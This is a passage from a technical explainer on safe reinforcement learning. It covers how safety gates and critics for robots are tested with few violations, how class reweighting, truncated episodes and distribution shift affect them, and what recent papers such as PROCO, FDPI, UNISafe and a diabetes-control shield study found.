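| 299 | 1% | 299,000 |
| 1,197 | 0.25% | 1,197,000 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2,995,000 |

In the earlier example of a 200-step episode, keeping the chance of a breach at 1% required a false admission rate of about 0.25%. A robot that takes 50 actions a second completes the necessary 1.2 million steps in under seven hours, but it has to fall 1,197 times during those steps.

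When violations are rare, the false rejection rate can be estimated much more precisely than the false admission rate. In 50,000 steps with 50 violations, the 49,950 safe steps are enough to estimate a false rejection rate of 5% to within about 0.2 percentage points, if the steps are independent. If the estimator admits none of the 50 violations, its false admission rate could still be as high as 5.8%, and a single admission raises that limit to 9.1%. The estimator must not have trained on the violations used to test it.

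The formula also applies to whole episodes. If 299 independent episodes pass without a breach, the breach rate per episode is below 1% at 95% confidence. But a policy with a true breach rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 episodes without a breach. A designer who wants good policies to pass the test has to run many more episodes and tolerate a few breaches.

### Why steps from one episode count for less

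The binomial formula assumes independent trials, but consecutive steps are not independent. A falling robot passes through similar states, so an estimator that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next. If a test set has 50 unsafe actions from only five falls, and the gate treats all the actions within a fall alike, the test amounts to five trials. The false admission rate could then be as high as 45%.

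Survey statisticians use a correction for such clusters. If the outcomes of m steps in an episode have an average correlation of r with each other, the steps are equivalent to about m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent steps. For example, 100 steps are equivalent to about two independent steps when r is 0.5, and about nine when r is 0.1.

Separate episodes can also resemble each other. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, the failures recorded while an ordinary agent was learning tended to be similar, so the researchers combined a million of its transitions with another million from random actions to make the failures more varied. They also kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. This removes many irrelevant safe steps, but each set of 100 transitions is still an example of only one violation.

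### Class imbalance and reweighting

Violations are scarce even in data collected to find them. *SRL-VIC* (2024), a method for robots that work in contact with objects, generated random states and actions that were likely to violate the constraint. Of the 40,018 transitions used to pretrain its safety critic, 185 (0.46%) contained a violation. If researchers had held out a fifth of these violations for testing, a test with no false admissions would have supported a false-admission rate below 7.8% at best.

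With such data, a classifier that labels everything safe is right 99.5% of the time, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier detects violations. Training is also erratic. A random batch of 256 examples has 1.2 violations on average, and about three in ten such batches have none.

A common remedy is to give each violation a larger weight in the loss, or to show violations to the model more often. This changes the meaning of the output. If violations count w times as much as safe examples and the true risk is p, the output that minimises the loss is

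p′ = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

With a weight of 100, an action with a true risk of 0.5% gets a score of 0.33. A gate that keeps its threshold at 0.05 will then refuse any action with a true risk above about 0.05%. To enforce a 5% limit, the designer has to raise the threshold to 0.84 or convert the scores back with

p = p′ / (p′ + w(1 − p′))

Discarding 99 of every 100 safe examples distorts the scores in the same way.

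If the environment is deterministic, each action has a true risk of 0 or 1, and the formula leaves both values unchanged. The weights then affect only how heavily training penalizes each mistake. In a random environment, they also bias a safety critic, because transitions that happened to end badly get more weight than equally likely ones that ended well. In both cases, the weights preserve the order of the ideal scores, at least for a classifier, and the model still has only 185 violations to learn from.

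Published comparisons can also omit the violations that occur while collecting pretraining data. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) compares its method with Recovery RL after pretraining Recovery RL's critic on 40,000 transitions, half from a random policy and half from a safe one. The plots leave out the violations in those transitions, which favours Recovery RL. Comparing violation counts across papers therefore requires checking how each paper treats pretraining.

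### Labels lost when an episode stops

An episode can end just before a violation would have occurred. If a robot starts to tip over at step 195 and would hit the ground at step 205, a 200-step limit ends the episode before the violation is recorded. For a classifier that predicts violations within the next 50 steps, the last 50 steps of every such episode have incomplete labels. The designer can leave those steps out of the training data.

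A safety critic can handle time limits better because its target for one step uses its own estimate for the next. At a time limit, the training program should keep using that estimate. If it treats the time limit as a natural ending, it sets the future risk to zero, and the recursion carries this error back to earlier steps.

Human intervention causes a harder problem than a time limit because it cuts off the dangerous episodes, rather than safe and unsafe ones alike. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, describe robot data in which an operator stops the run whenever the robot gets close to an obstacle. The final state is still safe, although the robot's momentum would have caused a collision. The recursion cannot infer that collision because no episode in the data shows what would have happened next.

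Xue and colleagues tested the effect on 17 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robots with safety constraints. They deleted all the unsafe data and trained several existing methods on the rest. FISOR, which learns a reachability critic from recorded data, met the safety standard on none of the tasks. CAPS and LSPC, also designed for recorded data, met it on one task and two tasks respectively. On a task where a four-legged robot runs in a circle between two boundaries, FISOR's critic failed to separate states where a violation was unavoidable from safe ones, and the policy crossed the boundaries to gain reward.

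### Thin data near the boundary

A gate's decisions depend most on the estimates close to its threshold. Data are often thinnest there, because a cautious policy stays away from the boundary and random actions tend to produce blatant violations. Suppose 4 of 100 recorded crossings of a bridge ended in a fall. The estimate is 4%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%, so we can't tell from these data whether the bridge meets a 5% limit. Even with 40 falls in 1,000 crossings, the interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%, which still includes the limit.

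Designers can help an estimator learn more from few violations by also labeling nearby states as dangerous. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) compares the two kinds of label on a simulated point robot whose gate relied on an inaccurate dynamics model. When only actual violations had a cost, breaches continued to accumulate during training and the task policy became unstable. A cost that rose near the boundary led to far fewer breaches.

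Xue and colleagues go further with PROCO, which generates synthetic violations. A language model, instructed to err on the side of caution, reads a description of the constraint and writes a program that labels states as safe or unsafe. A dynamics model learned from the safe data then simulates one step ahead from recorded states, and the critic trains on the simulated transitions that the program labels unsafe. With PROCO added, FISOR met the safety standard on 15 of the 17 tasks, CAPS on 12 and LSPC on 8. FISOR's average normalised cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where the safety limit is 1, but its average normalised reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14. The cautious labels probably explain much of this loss, because the program is meant to label between 10% and 30% of the safe data as unsafe.

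PROCO still depends on real violations to check the program. Xue and colleagues kept 100 unsafe examples per task and required the program to flag all of them. By the binomial formula, a perfect result on 100 independent examples allows a miss rate of up to 3%. This bound is optimistic because the language model revises its program after seeing its score on the same examples. On a walking task with a speed limit, the first version flagged 98 of the 100 and the second 99, so the language model widened the safety margin again, from 10% to 15%. Establishing the final program's miss rate would require a fresh set of violations.

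### A second policy that seeks out violations

In a simulator, the designer can cause more violations. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) train a second policy to do this in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*. Their method, FDPI, responds to what they call the safety paradox. As a policy gets safer, it produces fewer violations, so the critic becomes less accurate and the policy may become less safe again.

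Their critic learns the same quantity as an ordinary safety critic, the average of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. They analyse the simplest way to estimate it, which is to run the policy K times from one state and average the results. If N has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average relative error is at most

|ln γ| · σ/√K + (ln γ)² · σ²/γ^μ

Yang and colleagues then prove that a safer policy has a larger σ, which raises the limit on the error, but the proof covers only states from which a violation will eventually occur. It also requires each step to bring the agent closer to the violation with a probability of at least 50%, so it does not cover a policy that usually moves away from danger.

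A rising limit also doesn't prove that the error itself rises. A random walk like the one in their appendix shows how far apart the two can be. Say an agent starts ten steps from a violation and moves towards it with a probability of 90% at each step, and otherwise moves away. The violation takes 12.5 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7. If the probability falls to 60%, the average is 50 steps and the standard deviation 35. With a discount of 0.97, which Yang and colleagues use, and 100 runs, the limit on the relative error jumps from about 2% to over 500%. A direct calculation of the average error gives a rise from 0.6% to 5%. The safer agent also needs four times as many steps to complete 100 runs. If it has only the original number of steps, it completes 25 runs and the error is about 10%. The paradox therefore holds in this example, though the formula greatly exaggerates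 it. (The appendix also makes the variance grow too fast, because it treats the ten stages of the walk as one stage multiplied by ten.)

FDPI's second policy learns to maximise predicted violations while staying similar to the main policy. When the critic classifies more than 95% of recent states and actions as safe, the second policy collects half of the data. The total number of steps stays the same, so the extra violations replace safe data.

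The mixed data no longer reflect what the main policy would encounter, so FDPI corrects them with importance weights. To weight a state that the second policy reached, FDPI divides the main policy's probability of each action up to that point by the second policy's, then multiplies these ratios together. If the ratio is 0.9 for each of 20 actions, the weight is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. The weights mainly determine where the critic fits the data best, since the right target for a given state and action does not depend on which policy chose the action.

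Over long episodes such products shrink towards zero, so the new violations would hardly count. Yang and colleagues therefore cap the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their action probabilities differ. Their cap of 5 is loose, since it allows the typical weight to shrink about 150-fold with every action. When they raised it to 10, the average normalised cost across eight tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.060.

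They tested FDPI on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs each. Without the second policy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored data in nearly all tasks by the end of training. Adding the second policy raised that share about tenfold in most tasks. In the four tasks where they measured the critic's error, the errors clustered tightly around zero with the second policy and spread much more widely without it. The table gives results from the last tenth of training on four of the tasks.

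| Task | Violating steps per episode, without second policy | With second policy | Return, without | Return, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot reaching goals | 0.61 | 0.09 | 26.5 | 25.8 |
| Point robot pushing a box | 0.78 | 0.44 | 19.1 | 22.7 |
| Two-legged walker with a speed limit | 0.01 | 0.00 | 2,787 | 2,620 |
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 0.09 | 0.01 | 5,351 | 5,270 |

On the pushing task, results varied more among the five runs than between the two methods, so that improvement could be due to chance. An average of 0.09 violating steps per episode means that as many as 9% of episodes may have had a breach. SAC-Lag, a Lagrange-multiplier method that adjusts the weight on the safety constraint during training, matched the 0.09 on the goal task without a second policy, but its return was only 14.7.

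More violations did not always help. When the second policy started at a threshold of 90% instead of 95%, the average normalised cost fell from 0.003 to 0.001, but at 50% it rose to 0.020. Yang and colleagues suspect that the data at 50% had drifted too far from the main policy's behaviour. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the number of violations, because the second policy also changes where in the environment the data come from.

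FDPI is meant for training in a simulator, where extra violations do no damage. On a physical robot, its second policy would cause the accidents that the gate is supposed to prevent. But a critic trained in a simulator also learns any errors in that simulator.

### How the required number of samples grows

Theorists have worked out how much data safe learning needs in problems with a finite list of states and actions. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, study an agent that starts without any knowledge of which states are unsafe and sees only a noisy cost for each state it visits. They add up the amount by which the true cost exceeds its limit at each step, and safe steps cannot offset unsafe ones. For S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and T steps in all, their algorithm keeps this total to roughly

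√(ST) + S²AH²

apart from logarithmic factors. They also prove that any algorithm that always loses less than about 4% of the maximum reward must, on some problem, reach a total of order √(ST). The average violation per step then falls only as √(S/T). To halve it, the agent needs four times as many steps, and a problem with twice as many states needs twice as many steps for the same average.

The second term comes from transitions the algorithm has never seen, which it assumes cannot happen. At most S²AH transitions can contradict this assumption, and each can spoil the rest of an episode, which is at most H steps.

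If every unsafe state exceeds the cost limit by at least a fixed gap g, the total is at most about S/g + S²AH², however long training lasts. So the √(ST) growth must come from problems in which some unsafe states are barely over the limit. Each visit to such a state does little harm, but the estimator needs many visits to identify it as unsafe.

Xiong and colleagues also consider an agent that explores first and receives its reward function afterwards. It must then produce a policy that comes within ε of the best safe reward and has an expected violation of at most ε per episode. Their algorithm needs at most about

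(S²AH²/ε + H⁴SA/ε²) · (ln(1/δ) + S)

episodes, where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Doubling the episode length multiplies the H⁴ term by 16, and halving ε multiplies it by four. That term is present even without a safety constraint. The constraint adds the other term, which matters less and less as ε shrinks.

A result from September 2026 applies to chance constraints. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, allow the total discounted cost of an episode to exceed its budget with a probability of at most δ. The learner may try any action in any state as often as it likes, as in a simulator. It has to find a policy that respects δ and earns within ε of the best policy whose violation probability is at most δ − ρ, so ρ is a safety margin. Lu and Yi prove that the number of sampled transitions must be at least a constant times

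S · A · [1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²)]

Halving the margin quadruples the safety term (the one with ρ). Raising the discount from 0.99 to 0.999, which lengthens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 1,000, multiplies the safety term by 10 and the reward term by 1,000. The safety term is larger than the reward term only if the margin is smaller than the tolerated loss of reward, expressed as a share of the maximum. Lu and Yi also give an algorithm that needs no more data than this, up to logarithmic factors, if each action has few possible next states and a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem.

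The safety term grows with 1/ρ², whereas the binomial formula for an error-free test grows with 1/p. The lower bound grows faster because it covers the hardest problems, in which the permitted violation probability may be large, and distinguishing a probability of 50% from 49% takes far more trials than distinguishing 1% from zero.

The difference is just as large for tests of a finished policy. For policies trained on sampled episodes, Lu and Yi run a final check on 2 · ln(2m/ζ)/ρ² fresh episodes for each of m constraints, where ζ is the chance of a wrong verdict and ρ is the margin. With one constraint, a 5% chance of error and a margin of 0.01, the check requires 73,778 episodes. If a test produces no violations, only 299 episodes are enough to support a violation rate below 1% under the binomial formula.

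None of these totals applies directly to a neural network. A robot with 20 joints, each in one of 10 positions, has 10²⁰ states, so visiting them all is impossible. A network can learn from far less data because it generalizes from the states it has seen to similar ones, but the theorems do not establish when this is safe.

### Experiments that vary the amount of data

Few experiments seem to vary the number of violations in the training data and report the resulting breaches. Xue and colleagues ran one on their 17 tasks, training FISOR on 10%, 20%, 50% or all of the available unsafe data, with and without PROCO's synthetic violations. When unsafe data were scarce, the version with synthetic violations was much safer. There was a trade-off only with the full set, where PROCO was safer but FISOR alone earned more reward.

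The cost of PROCO's policy rose moderately as Xue and colleagues added more real violations. They suggest that the policy imitated the unsafe actions, because it learns partly by imitating recorded ones. Violations that help the critic can therefore harm the policy if both train on the same data. The experiment measured the final policy's cost and reward, so it cannot show how the critic's false admission rate changed with the number of violations.

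Lu and Yi varied the number of samples in a simulated power network with a battery, where the chance of excessive overload had to stay below 15%. Their algorithm returns a policy only if it can certify from the data that the policy meets this limit. With 1,500 samples for each state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. With 5,000, it found the best permitted policy every time. A competing method, which limited the expected cost, returned no policy with 10,000 samples or fewer. Algorithms of this kind return no policy when they have too little data, whereas an ordinary critic trained on too few violations still scores every action.

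## What happens when the policy or the environment changes?

Even an estimator trained on plenty of violations can fail in use. Its error rates are measured on one mix of states and actions in one environment. Training the policy changes that mix, and moving the agent somewhere new can also change the environment. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and four kinds matter for a gate.

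| What changes | Example for a walking robot | Does the risk of a given action in a given state change? |
|---|---|---|
| The states the policy visits | The robot starts using stairs it used to avoid | No |
| The actions the policy picks | It takes longer strides than any in the data | No |
| The dynamics | The floor is now wet | Yes |
| The base rate of violations | Loose floor panels, which its sensors barely register, become more common | Yes, as far as the sensors can tell |

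The two "no" entries apply to a classifier of immediate violations. A safety critic's score also depends on how the policy acts later, so a new policy can change the correct score for an old action.

### A limit on the error for new states and actions

If only the policy changes, a simple bound links the old error rate to the new one. Let p_old(s, a) be the probability of a state and action in the test data and p_new(s, a) the probability in use. Let e(s, a) be 1 if the gate admits an unsafe action and 0 otherwise. The average of e over the test data is the rate of admitted violations, which was 0.2% per step in the earlier gate example. In use, the rate is

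Σ p_new · e = Σ (p_new / p_old) · p_old · e ≤ C · Σ p_old · e

where C is the largest value of the ratio p_new / p_old. If no state and action becomes more than ten times as likely, the rate can rise from 0.2% to at most 2%. At 2% per step, the chance of a breach in 200 independent steps is 98%, up from 33%.

The rate rises that far only if the errors occur in states the new policy visits more often. Suppose the old policy spent 1% of its steps on a narrow bridge, and every admitted violation happened there. A new policy that spends 10% of its steps on the bridge raises the rate to the full 2%. If all the admitted violations had happened elsewhere, the same change would have lowered the rate to 0.18%.

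The ratio is the product of two parts, one for states and one for actions:

p_new / p_old = [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

Here d is how often the policy visits a state, and π is how often it picks an action there. A designer can limit the change in π directly during training, but the change in d can grow with every step. Even if the new policy increases each action's probability by a factor of at most 1.05, after 50 steps it can reach some states about 11 times as often (1.05⁵⁰).

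The bound fails where the old data have no coverage, because p_old is zero there and the ratio is not finite. If the robot now spends 1% of its steps on stairs that never appear in the test data, the gate could admit a violation at every one of them without contradicting the old error rate. The designer has to add the uncovered share to the bound. With a ratio of 10 elsewhere, the limit becomes 2% + 1% = 3%.

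In practice, coverage is a matter of judgement, because a robot with continuous joint angles almost never returns to exactly the same state. The designer has to decide which new states are close enough to old ones for the network's estimates to still be reliable.

### Generating the actions that the data lack

Some methods fill the gaps in coverage with artificial examples. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) does this for an agent that learns only from recordings. Its method, FASP, first labels a recorded state and action "unsafe" if the discounted cost of a violation later in the recording exceeds 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a cost of 1 per violation, the violation has to occur within 13 steps.

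FASP then trains a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a state and action into a short code and reconstructs them from it. The network also receives the look-ahead score and the remaining cost in the recording. FASP can generate new state-action pairs by feeding the network different codes, and a safety classifier identifies the unsafe ones.

The program generates unfamiliar pairs by setting the look-ahead score and remaining cost slightly outside the range in the data. It then passes each pair through the network again and keeps those that are reconstructed poorly, since such a network usually reconstructs familiar data well. Training then raises the cost critic's estimates for the unsafe and unfamiliar pairs and lowers the reward critic's, so the policy learns to avoid them.

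This procedure varies the score and the cost rather than searching directly for unfamiliar actions. The program might therefore never generate a stride longer than any in the recordings if that stride has an ordinary score and remaining cost.

The proof that the cost estimates end up high enough has a similar gap. Each estimate in the proof gets an added term proportional to d_gen(s, a) / d_data(s, a), the density of generated pairs divided by the density of recorded ones. The denominator is zero for any pair absent from the recordings. The training loss also includes the generated pairs, which would avoid the problem, but Tao and colleagues define d_data in the proof over the recordings alone.

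The safety classifier trains on the recorded pairs and their reconstructions, and each reconstruction keeps the label of its original. Tao and colleagues justify this with a further assumption, that similar actions in similar states lead to a similar number of violations. They call this assumption mild, which is true far from the safety boundary, but it fails near the boundary. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres from a wall, stops 15 centimetres short if it brakes at 6.7 m/s². At 6.6 m/s² it needs 30.3 metres and hits the wall, so a 1.5% change in the action reverses the label.

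Such mistakes make the classifier's training data least reliable near the boundary between safe and unsafe actions, where a small error is most likely to change the decision. For example, suppose recorded actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every action above 0.5 is unsafe, and reconstruction shifts each action by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.05. Only about 4% of the reconstructions get the wrong label, but the share rises to 32% among those within 0.05 of the boundary. Half of these wrong labels mark an unsafe action as safe.

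If outcomes are random, the true risk can change more gradually. Suppose it changes by at most two percentage points for each 1% change in the action, and reconstruction changes the action by up to 3%. The risk could then rise by up to six points. Even an action with zero risk is only five points below a 5% limit, so this bound cannot guarantee that any "safe" label is correct.

The FASP experiments measured the final policy's reward and cost, so they do not test the labels. Across nine simulated tasks, FASP had an average normalised reward of 0.72 and an average cost of 0.08, where the safety limit is 1. FISOR, the method that learns a reachability critic from recordings, had a reward of 0.48 and a cost of 0.25. FASP earned more reward on every task, but the cost comparison is less clear because nearly all of FISOR's cost came from one running task, where it reached 2.31. FISOR had zero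 cost on seven of the nine tasks, compared with four for FASP.

Tao and colleagues also tested robustness to shift by training on smaller portions of the data for three driving tasks. With a quarter of the data, FASP stayed within the limit, while a policy that imitated safe recordings exceeded it. Less data means thinner coverage, but the cars still drove in the same simulator, so the experiment did not test a change in dynamics.

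### Treating unfamiliar futures as failures

A gate can also check for unfamiliar situations while the agent is acting. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) presents such a gate for robots that work from camera images. It uses a world model, a network that turns images into a compact state and predicts how an action will change that state. A reachability critic then trains only on futures that the world model predicts.

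A world model produces confident predictions even where it has no data. In one example, a simulated car must avoid a rectangular region that no training run ever entered. When the model simulates a drive into the region, the predicted images show the car jumping to a safe place. A critic trained on this prediction wrongly learns that driving into the region is safe.

The method, UNISafe, detects such predictions with an ensemble, a set of five or ten networks trained separately on the same data to predict the next state. Each network outputs an average and a spread. UNISafe measures how much the predictions differ with

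u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

where H is an entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. If five networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero. The environment is random there, but the networks have learned how random. If the five predictions are equally narrow and far apart, u is ln 5, or about 1.61, which suggests that the data do not settle the answer. The measure therefore separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

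A predicted step counts as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. In the convention of Seo and colleagues, negative values mean failure, and the harm function becomes

min{known safety margin, κ · (ε − u)}

where κ is a positive scaling factor. Because the reachability critic trains on this function, it also learns to reject actions that will later make an unfamiliar situation unavoidable. If even the fallback action has a u above ε, the robot can stop and ask for help.

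Seo and colleagues set the threshold ε with a conformal method on recordings kept out of training. The resulting guarantee limits how often familiar steps count as unfamiliar, but not how many real hazards fall below ε.

In a test on the simulated car, with 1,000 safe drives as the only training data, the filter accepted about 5% of the unsafe states and rejected about 7% of the safe ones. It therefore identified most of a danger zone that was absent from its data. The result depended heavily on the threshold, and raising ε by 0.3 led the filter to accept 56% of the unsafe states.

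In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The world model trained on 3,000 recorded attempts, both safe and unsafe, and each filter then ran on 1,000 new starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
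| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with a measure that includes randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe had a third fewer failures than the filter that accounted only for recorded failures, but it overrode the task policy five times as often. The version in the last row had slightly fewer failures than UNISafe, but it often stopped the robot from finishing the task because it could not distinguish random outcomes from unfamiliar ones.

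Seo and colleagues had a physical robot arm playing Jenga replay 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower still collapsed in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. Unlike a replayed sequence, a person or a learning policy would react to corrections and might find a way around the filter.

The networks can agree on a wrong prediction because they all train on the same data and can make the same mistake. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that predictions can be wrong even in familiar regions. Changed dynamics are a bigger problem. Because u depends only on the current state and the proposed action, if a block looks the same but is now heavier, the networks will still agree in predicting the old outcome. To detect the change, the robot would have to compare the prediction with what happened after it moved the block.

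### A controller trained on one patient

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a change in dynamics affects safety. They simulated diabetes treatment, where the same dose of insulin affects patients differently. Every five minutes the agent could recommend insulin or a meal. It saw glucose readings, recent doses and recent meals, but not the patient's insulin sensitivity or rate of absorption.

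The study covered eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms, three types of treatment and three age groups. Each policy was trained on a single virtual patient and then treated nine others for seven simulated days without further training. The results for the training patients also cover seven days, so longer episodes should not explain the difference.

The main measure was the share of time that glucose stayed between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. Seven of the eight algorithms kept their training patients in this range for 83% to 89% of the time, and new patients for 74% to 78%. Kwon and colleagues give more than 80% of time in range and a clinical risk index below 5 as examples of safety targets. All seven met both targets on the training patients, and none met either on the new ones. The eighth, PCPO, controlled neither group well.

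Training on one patient is a severe test, and a more varied training group might narrow the gap. The comparison also doesn't include policies trained on the new patients, so part of the gap may be due to those patients being harder to treat.

To reduce the gap, Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts glucose for the next two hours under several candidate actions. Its model learns a set of typical glucose curves from simulated patients. For a new patient, it finds the mix of curves that best fits that patient's recent readings, so it can adapt without retraining. The shield penalises an action if the predicted glucose falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold.

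The table gives the new patients' time in range with the shield for four of the algorithms, with the gain in percentage points in brackets.

| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2 with pump | Type 2 without pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 85.5% (+4.7) | 95.1% (+13.5) | 80.0% (+5.2) |
| PPO-Lag | 85.6% (+8.1) | 93.0% (+14.2) | 81.8% (+4.5) |
| TRPO-Lag | 82.7% (+5.8) | 81.4% (+4.1) | 73.4% (+0.7) |
| PCPO | 35.1% (−0.1) | 43.6% (+2.0) | 45.1% (+2.9) |

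The shield helped most algorithms but could not correct PCPO's policy, because it only adjusts the probabilities of actions that the policy already proposes. For patients without a pump, it also made glucose fluctuate more under three algorithms, including PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag.

The penalty makes bad actions less likely without ruling them out. It subtracts 5, 10 or 15 from the logarithm of an action's probability before the program rescales the probabilities. If the policy gives 99% to an action that the shield rejects and 1% to the alternatives, the agent still takes the rejected action 40% of the time with a penalty of 5, and about 0.4% of the time with a penalty of 10.

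Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for actions that pass the check, using the same margin rule as for a gate. If the threshold is 70 + ε, and the probability that the model overestimates glucose by more than ε at some point in the two hours is at most α, then glucose stays at or above 70 with a probability of at least 1 − α. Their threshold is 80, so ε is 10, which they chose because it is about twice the model's root-mean-square error of 4.4 in the main prediction test.

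The model's predictions were less accurate for new patients. The mean absolute error was 2.8 in the main test, but in a separate test on unseen data it ranged from 8.1 for adults with type 2 diabetes and a pump to 30.0 for children with type 1. In five of the nine patient groups, the average error was larger than the margin of 10. Fitting the curves to each patient reduced the errors by only 1% to 10% compared with using one fixed mix for each type of diabetes. These averages include harmless underestimates, so they do not show how often the model overestimates glucose by more than 10. But the guarantee depends on the largest overestimate in two hours, so in those five groups it probably holds only with a large α.

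The shield also turns off its predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, because small amounts of noise there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections. In this range, which includes the limit of 70, only fixed dose rules constrain the policy. These rules are part of the shield, so the gains in the table do not show how much the predictions contributed.

### When violations become more common

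A well-calibrated score can become wrong when the base rate of unsafe cases changes, even if safe and unsafe cases each produce the same inputs as before. When the robot walks over floor panels, a loose panel vibrates slightly more than a sound one, so vibration is a weak clue that a panel is loose. In a second building, loose and sound panels vibrate as they did in the first, but more of the panels are loose, so the same vibration should now lead to a higher estimate.

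Let b be the old violation rate, b′ the new one and p the old calibrated estimate. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is

p′ = p · (b′/b) / [p · (b′/b) + (1 − p) · (1 − b′)/(1 − b)]

If the violation rate rises from 2% to 10%, an old estimate of 1% becomes

0.01 × 5 / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.918) ≈ 5.2%

A gate with a 5% risk limit should therefore refuse this action, although its old score was far below the limit. An old score of 5% now means a risk of about 22%. To keep the risk limit at 5% without changing the scores, the designer has to lower the threshold to about 0.96%. These figures come from the previous section's formula for reweighted violations, with a weight of 5.4.

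The gate's false admission and false rejection rates stay the same in this case, because the scores within each class have not changed. Only the mix of the two classes has. This gives the operator a way to estimate the new violation rate without waiting for breaches. The example gate refuses 90% of unsafe actions and 5% of safe ones, so its share of refusals is

0.90 · b′ + 0.05 · (1 − b′)

The filter refuses 6.7% of all proposals when the violation rate is 2%, and 13.5% when the rate is 10%. If refusals rise to 13.5%, the operator can therefore infer a violation rate of 10%, provided that unsafe cases look the same as before.

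The correction is wrong if violations have become more common because a new policy proposes riskier actions. If the estimator's inputs include everything that affects the risk, an action with a true risk of 1% still has that risk whichever policy proposes it, so raising the estimate to 5.2% would only cause needless refusals. The correction is also wrong on a wet floor, because unsafe steps there may look exactly like steps that used to be safe. The operator can't tell from a higher violation rate alone which of these changes has occurred.

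### How a working gate can make its estimator forget

The gate itself also causes a shift. Many agents keep learning from a memory of recent steps, in which new data replace the oldest. Suppose the memory holds a million steps, and 2% of them, or 20,000, were violations before the gate was switched on. If the gate cuts the rate to 0.2%, 2,000 violations are left once a million new steps have replaced the old ones. If the gate meets the stricter rate of 0.005% per step, only 50 are left, and about one in 78 training batches of 256 steps contains a violation.

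The network's weights keep changing to fit the safe steps, and its estimates for dangerous actions can drift down because the data contain no examples of those actions to correct them. The density-ratio bound does not prevent this, because actions that the gate always blocks have zero probability in the new data, and a low error on those data places no limit on the error for the blocked actions. Once an estimate falls below the threshold, the gate allows the action and the violations return. Training on these violations raises the estimate until the gate blocks the action again, and the cycle can repeat.

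Zachary Lipton and colleagues called this cycle a Sisyphean curse in 2016. Their remedy, intrinsic fear, trained a separate classifier to recognise states a few steps before a catastrophe. The method stored dangerous states in their own memory, and the classifier's score lowered the value of approaching such states during training.

The 2026 experiments on the safety paradox did not track whether the critic forgot particular violations. Seo and colleagues did not study forgetting either, and they trained each filter once on a fixed dataset, but their experiment gives some idea of what a critic can learn from data with few violations. They combined 1,000 safe drives of the simulated car with different numbers of random drives, some of which hit an obstacle. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, so guessing gives 50%.

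| Random drives added | Share of data in the failure region | Balanced accuracy, known failures only | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 97% | 97% |

The ordinary filter did no better than guessing when its data contained no failures. It reached 79% with only ten random drives, which suggests that keeping even a few old violations is worthwhile. UNISafe did much better than the ordinary filter when failures were scarce because it treated the region missing from the data as dangerous, but this advantage disappeared once failures were plentiful.

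The simplest protection against forgetting is to store violations permanently and include some in every batch. This inflates the estimated violation probabilities, as any reweighting toward violations does, so the designer has to correct them. Stored violations can also become outdated. For example, a fall recorded on a wet floor gives the wrong label once the floor is dry.

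## Why does policy optimisation find the estimator's mistakes?

A change of policy can raise or lower a gate's error rate, depending on which states and actions the new policy visits. Training changes the policy systematically, making actions more likely if they earn reward and pass the gate, or if their estimated risk is low. An unsafe action can meet either condition if the estimator understates its risk. Even an estimator whose errors average zero over all actions can therefore underestimate the risk of the actions the agent takes.

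### Choosing among many noisy estimates

Many gates compare several candidate actions at each step. Suppose that every candidate in some state is unsafe, and the gate wrongly admits each one with a probability of 5%. If the errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one of n candidates is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

This is 5% for one candidate, 56% for 16 and 99.4% for 100, although the false admission rate is 5% throughout.

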